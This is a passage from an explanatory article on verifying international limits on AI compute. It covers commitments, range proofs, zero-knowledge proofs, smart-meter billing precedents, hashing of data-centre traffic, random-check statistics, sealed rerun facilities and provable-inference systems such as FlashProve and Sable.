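Suppose the cap of 10 million applies to everything the developer rented in. The verifier can divide g^10,000,000 by the commitment to the inflow, which gives a commitment to the unused part of the cap. The developer then has to prove that this unused part isn't negative.

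This takes some care because exponents wrap around like the hours on a clock. In the toy version they repeat every 11 steps, so −2 looks the same as 9. A range proof shows that a hidden number lies between two limits and hasn't wrapped around. One common method uses binary digits:

1. The developer writes the unused part, 3,000,000, as 24 binary digits and commits to each digit separately.
2. It proves that each of these commitments contains either 0 or 1, without revealing which.
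3. The verifier raises the commitments to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and multiplies the results. If the product equals the commitment to the unused part, that part is between 0 and about 16.8 million.

If the developer had rented 12 million chip-hours, the unused part would be −2 million. At realistic sizes, this would wrap around to a number with more than 70 decimal digits, which is too large to write with 24 binary digits.

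The second step needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. The simplest case is proving that a commitment contains zero, which means that C = hʳ for some r that the developer knows. The developer picks a random k and sends T = hᵏ. The verifier replies with a random number e, and the developer answers with z = k + e × r. The verifier then checks that

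h^z = T × C^e

The random k hides r from the verifier. A developer that didn't know a suitable r could prepare an answer for only one value of e.

To prove that a commitment contains 0 or 1, the developer runs two of these proofs together, one on C and one on C ÷ g. The protocol lets the developer fake either one but not both, and the verifier can't tell which one is real.

The developer can use the same two commitments to prove quite different statements. The table compares the developer that rented 7 million in and 1 million out with one that rented 60 million in and 54 million out. Each also has its own chips, which can supply 3 million.

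| Statement | 7 in, 1 out | 60 in, 54 out |
|---|---|---|
| Net rentals were at most 10 million | Can prove it | Can prove it |
| Access to compute, including its own chips, was at most 10 million | Can prove it | Can prove it |
| Rentals from others were at most 10 million | Can prove it | Can't prove it |

In each case the verifier learns only that the statement is true. A gross statement therefore keeps the developer's figures as secret as a net one does, and it reveals less than ordinary netting, which discloses the figure of 6 million. Secrecy was the best argument for netting, but it gives no reason to prefer the net statement over the gross one, so the parties can choose whichever matches the rule.

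Both sides have to agree beforehand on the statement to be proved. If the verifier could keep asking about new limits, 24 answers would be enough to find the inflow to the nearest chip-hour.

### Private electricity bills

Researchers designed a system like this for household electricity more than fifteen years ago, when privacy objections had stalled the compulsory rollout of smart meters in the Netherlands. Utilities wanted half-hourly readings so that they could charge more at busy times, but such readings show when people eat, work and go out. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) showed that a utility could charge a different price for each half-hour without seeing the readings.

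The meter commits to each reading, then numbers and signs the commitment. It gives the household the reading and its r. At the end of the period, the household's own computer works out the bill and sends it to the utility with the signed commitments. The utility raises each commitment to the power of the price for that half-hour and multiplies the results to get a commitment to the correct bill. The household opens that commitment by revealing the combined r.

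Suppose a household uses 3 kWh at 10 cents and 2 kWh at 30 cents, so the bill is 90 cents. If A and B are the commitments to 3 and 2, then A¹⁰ × B³⁰ is a commitment to 90. The utility can't tell whether the household used this combination, 9 kWh all at the low price, or 3 kWh all at the high price.

The numbering stops a household from leaving out an expensive half-hour, because the utility knows how many readings to expect. A meter that recorded at irregular times would also have to sign the total number of readings. This would apply to a meter for chip rentals, which don't follow a timetable.

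Rial and Danezis proved that the utility learns only the bill and the number of readings, and that the household can't submit a false bill undetected, provided the cryptography holds and nobody tampers with the meter. They also measured how long it took to bill 1,000 readings (about three weeks' worth) on one core of a server of the time. The figures below are for the stronger of their two security settings.

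| | Price depends only on the time | Price also depends on the hidden amount |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating the proof | 4 milliseconds | 41 seconds |
| Checking it | 35 milliseconds | 89 seconds |
| Data sent | 250 kilobytes | 10.6 megabytes |

At the speed in the first column, a single core could check three weeks of bills for all 27 million British households in about 12 days. The second column covers tariffs with bands, such as one that charges 2 per unit for the first three units, 5 for the next four and 8 after that. The household then needs range proofs to show which band each reading falls in without revealing the reading. The paper's range proofs use squares instead of binary digits, because a whole number n is non-negative exactly when 4n + 1 is a sum of three squares. A cap on chip rentals would also need a range proof, but only one for the quarter's total instead of one for each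 reading.

The meter does little work. According to Danezis's slides for OWASP, *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014), it sends eight bytes per reading and doesn't need to send the commitments, because the household can reconstruct them.

Others developed the idea further. *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum, 2011) put the proofs in a separate plug-in component. Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss later let one user combine readings from several meters, as a developer with several data centres would have to, and made proofs for complicated tariffs more efficient. Eccles and Halak found that their own version took 71 seconds to make one commitment on a cheap Raspberry Pi and about 1.1 seconds on a desktop computer. Even 71 seconds is short enough for half-hourly readings, and a data centre could easily afford a faster processor.

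A developer could also add random noise to the gross figures before publishing them. Differential privacy is a way of choosing the noise to limit how much one person's or company's data can affect the probability of any published result. Suppose no single customer's contract can change a developer's total by more than 1 million chip-hours. Noise of typically about 1 million chip-hours can then keep any one contract from changing the probability of any result by more than a factor of about 2.7. But if the cap is 10 million and the true total is 9.5 million, the published figure will be above the cap about 30% of the time, and a developer that used 10.5 million will appear to comply just as often. The noise also averages out if the developer publishes many figures about the same contracts. Differential privacy therefore suits statistics about a whole industry better than a limit on one company.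 Eccles and Halak cite one household scheme that adds noise to bills and repays the excess as rebates, and another that uses a battery to blur the readings.

### Hashing all of a data centre's traffic

Pedersen commitments work well for a few numbers that a meter can count, but many rules on AI concern what the chips did, and the evidence for that is a huge volume of data. Cankaya and colleagues use hashes for this data. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, here 256 bits long, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. Like a commitment, a hash ensures that nobody can change the data undetected. But hashes can't be added together to check a total, as Pedersen commitments can, so a person or a machine has to examine the data later.

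In this design, devices on every link between the data centre and the outside world hash all traffic in both directions. The verifier stores the hashes and the developer stores the traffic. At any later time, the verifier can pick some of the hashes at random. The developer must then send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks that it produces the same traffic.

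The developer would worry that the verifier's device might leak secrets, and the verifier would worry that the developer might alter the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues use passive glass splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, so that each side can watch what the other's equipment sends. This avoids relying on any chip that both sides would have to trust. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two.

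Unlike a Pedersen commitment, a hash contains no secret r, so the verifier may be able to guess what was hashed. If each hash covered a single token of a chatbot's answer, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the match. To prevent this, the researchers suggest sending at least ten tokens in each message or hashing 100 packets of traffic together.

For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the hashes would take up at most 200 petabytes a year, based on its estimated traffic. Storing the developer's copy of its outgoing traffic would require hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

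### How many random checks are enough

If a share p of the records is false, one random check misses the problem with probability 1 − p, and k checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of finding a problem that affects 0.1% of the records, regardless of how many records the site has.

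The first two columns below come from Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The third applies them to the earlier cluster of 50,000 chips, which can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. It assumes that every record represents the same amount of computing.

| Checks, all of them clean | False share ruled out with 95% confidence | Same share of the cluster's operations |
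|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | Above 0.30% | 4.7 × 10²³ |
| 3,000 | Above 0.10% | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 10,000 | Above 0.030% | 4.7 × 10²² |

Even 100 checks would rule out false records for as much computing as the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. This is far better than the power measurements achieved, but those tried to account for everything the chips did, while the traffic records cover only work that sends something across the boundary. Cankaya and colleagues say that tapping these links directly prevents the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre, but not the work itself, so the verifier would still need compute accounting.

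Random checks are also much less likely to catch a single violation than repeated ones. A terabyte of weights is about a hundred-thousandth of what the largest site in the earlier examples might send in a month. If all records are the same size, 3,200 checks have only a 3% chance of picking a record that contains part of the weights. The verifier would need about 310,000 checks for a 95% chance.

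### Rerunning the work in a sealed room

The *System Overview* describes a complete system for rival states that includes the hashing device. It is a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya, who also led the hashing paper, calls the overview a draft and asks experts to point out its mistakes.

The main addition is a small sealed facility inside the developer's own data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site. It contains at least three separate computer systems with different hardware and software. The developer trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. When the verifier challenges a hash, all three receive the same data, and each of them

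1. checks that the data matches the hash and the developer's description of it;
2. reruns the computation and compares the result with the record;
3. tests whether the work broke the rules, for instance by using a model that nobody had approved.

The facility releases a result only if all three systems agree. If nothing is wrong, the result may be only the list of hashes the systems checked. Nuclear inspectors have tried something similar, putting measurements of real warheads through sealed instruments, called information barriers, that show only a pass or a fail.

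Rerunning a large model needs fast chips, which are too complicated for anyone to vet completely. Each side therefore uses a small, simple device of its own to give instructions and compare results, and leaves the heavy calculation to ordinary AI chips. Those chips never receive the answer the developer claimed, so a compromised chip can't copy it.

The rerun also has to match exactly. AI chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. Cankaya would have the developer record details such as the software version and how many requests the chips handled at once, so the facility can reproduce the rounding.

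If the developer can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya says the parties would need to study typical false alarms in advance and agree on how to investigate them. Otherwise a developer could pass off cheating as a malfunction, or be accused of a violation because of a bug.

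On this view, random checks are enough because a state that joins an agreement and cheats wants to stay hidden. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Random checks give little protection against a state that would accept the penalty in exchange for a decisive lead.

### Are totals too coarse to be useful?

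Cankaya would collect all this detail because, the paper argues, a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, reveals little about whether a state is secretly developing or using AI. The rules it has in mind would require AI systems to reason in ways people can follow, require developers to report models during and after training, and forbid some uses of AI, as well as any use of a model before it is approved. A range proof on chip-hours would not help enforce any of these rules. It could not detect a forbidden use such as fraud, for example, if that took no more computing than helping with homework, which may well be the case.

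Baker and colleagues argue the opposite for narrower rules. If an agreement restricts only how states develop AI, the verifier can confirm how much computing went to development and how much to other purposes, then examine only the development work in detail. It doesn't need to check what the models said to customers. Likewise, if a rule covers only deployment, the verifier needs to examine only the deployment work in detail.

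The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Baker and colleagues also say the distinction between training and inference is too coarse for most of the rules they consider. One reason is that developers increasingly use inference to produce training data, so the two categories overlap. Their narrower rules are exceptions, and they call some of those rules blunt.

A cap on access to compute limits the total, so recording every customer's request would be needlessly intrusive. A limit on each model's training compute also applies to a total, but checking it requires evidence about individual jobs. A range proof can show that the hidden total is below 10²⁵ FLOP only after someone has established which jobs contributed to the model.

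### What proofs about large models cost in 2026

Cankaya's first choice is the sealed facility, but zero-knowledge proofs could replace it. The developer would prove mathematically that a committed model produced a particular answer, without giving the verifier's hardware access to any secret data.

Until recently, many researchers considered this impractical. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. In March, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, by Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, said full proofs required a prohibitive amount of computation and proposed committing to a record of the calculation and opening random parts of it.

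Much larger systems appeared in November. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which handles a model with about 400 billion parameters, although each token uses only 16 billion of them. The paper mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as one possible use. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a rival system and compares it with FlashProve.

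| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Cost compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes | 106 to 477 mebibytes |
| What one proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply |

FlashProve's cost figure comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. At these rates, a developer would need dozens of extra chips for each one serving customers to prove everything. Proving a random sample is much cheaper. Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one chip, at a cost of about 6.4 cents, to prove a 4,096-token request on a 32-billion-parameter model. The 3,200 checks that find a 0.1% problem would take about 82 chip-hours and cost roughly $205.

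But Sable isn't suitable for secret models. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, which would take less than a week at 3,200 proofs a day. FlashProve avoids this. At the 111 tokens per second that Solberg reports for one H100 chip, it could process 3,200 texts of 1,024 tokens in about eight hours, but by default it would prove only one token for each text.

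Cankaya made the same argument for sampling with an older, slower system that needed 803 seconds per proof. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips working on proofs could show each day, with 95% confidence, that the false share was no more than 0.028%. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya expects the proofs to need ten times as many chips, or only 0.5% of the fleet.

These proofs also work on whole numbers, while AI companies normally run models with rounded decimals, so Sable proves the output of a modified model. In one test, the modified model's first choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Other modified models, however, scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs that wouldn't require a company to change how it runs its models, but leaves hiding the model's architecture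 for later.

Training is harder, because a single run can involve trillions of tokens. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 130.6 seconds to prove a 512-token sample for a model with 13 billion parameters, excluding the time needed to commit to the weights. At that speed, proving a run of ten trillion tokens would take about 81,000 years on the same equipment, so a verifier could check only random samples of a training run this way.

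### What a proof can't repair

A proof shows only that the developer did the arithmetic correctly on the numbers it locked away. If a meter recorded 7 million chip-hours when the developer had rented 60 million, the developer's proof that it stayed below 10 million would still pass every check. Household billing also depends on accurate meters. According to Microsoft's summary of Rial and Danezis's work (2016), the utility relies on tamper-evident hardware for correct readings, as it does with conventional meters.

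Rentals offer some protection that power readings don't, because two companies know the amount. If the supplier and the developer each commit to the number of chip-hours in a contract, the verifier can divide one commitment by the other and ask for a proof that the result is a commitment to zero, which would show that the two figures match. The companies would then have to collude to report a false figure. This doesn't help if both answer to the government that wants to cheat, as MIRI's threat model assumes.

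Nor can any proof reveal a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about, because the developer commits to nothing there.

Most of the hardware for the AI designs doesn't exist yet either. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined attack. Cankaya's draft leaves open how to install the network devices securely, how to power them, and what kinds of traffic a real AI data centre sends. Cankaya and colleagues say their device still needs testing in practice. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, but they estimate that a large site sends out around 320 gigabits per second. They note that similar equipment already runs at 100 gigabits per second and that a site could use many devices side by side. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers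 for a few months.
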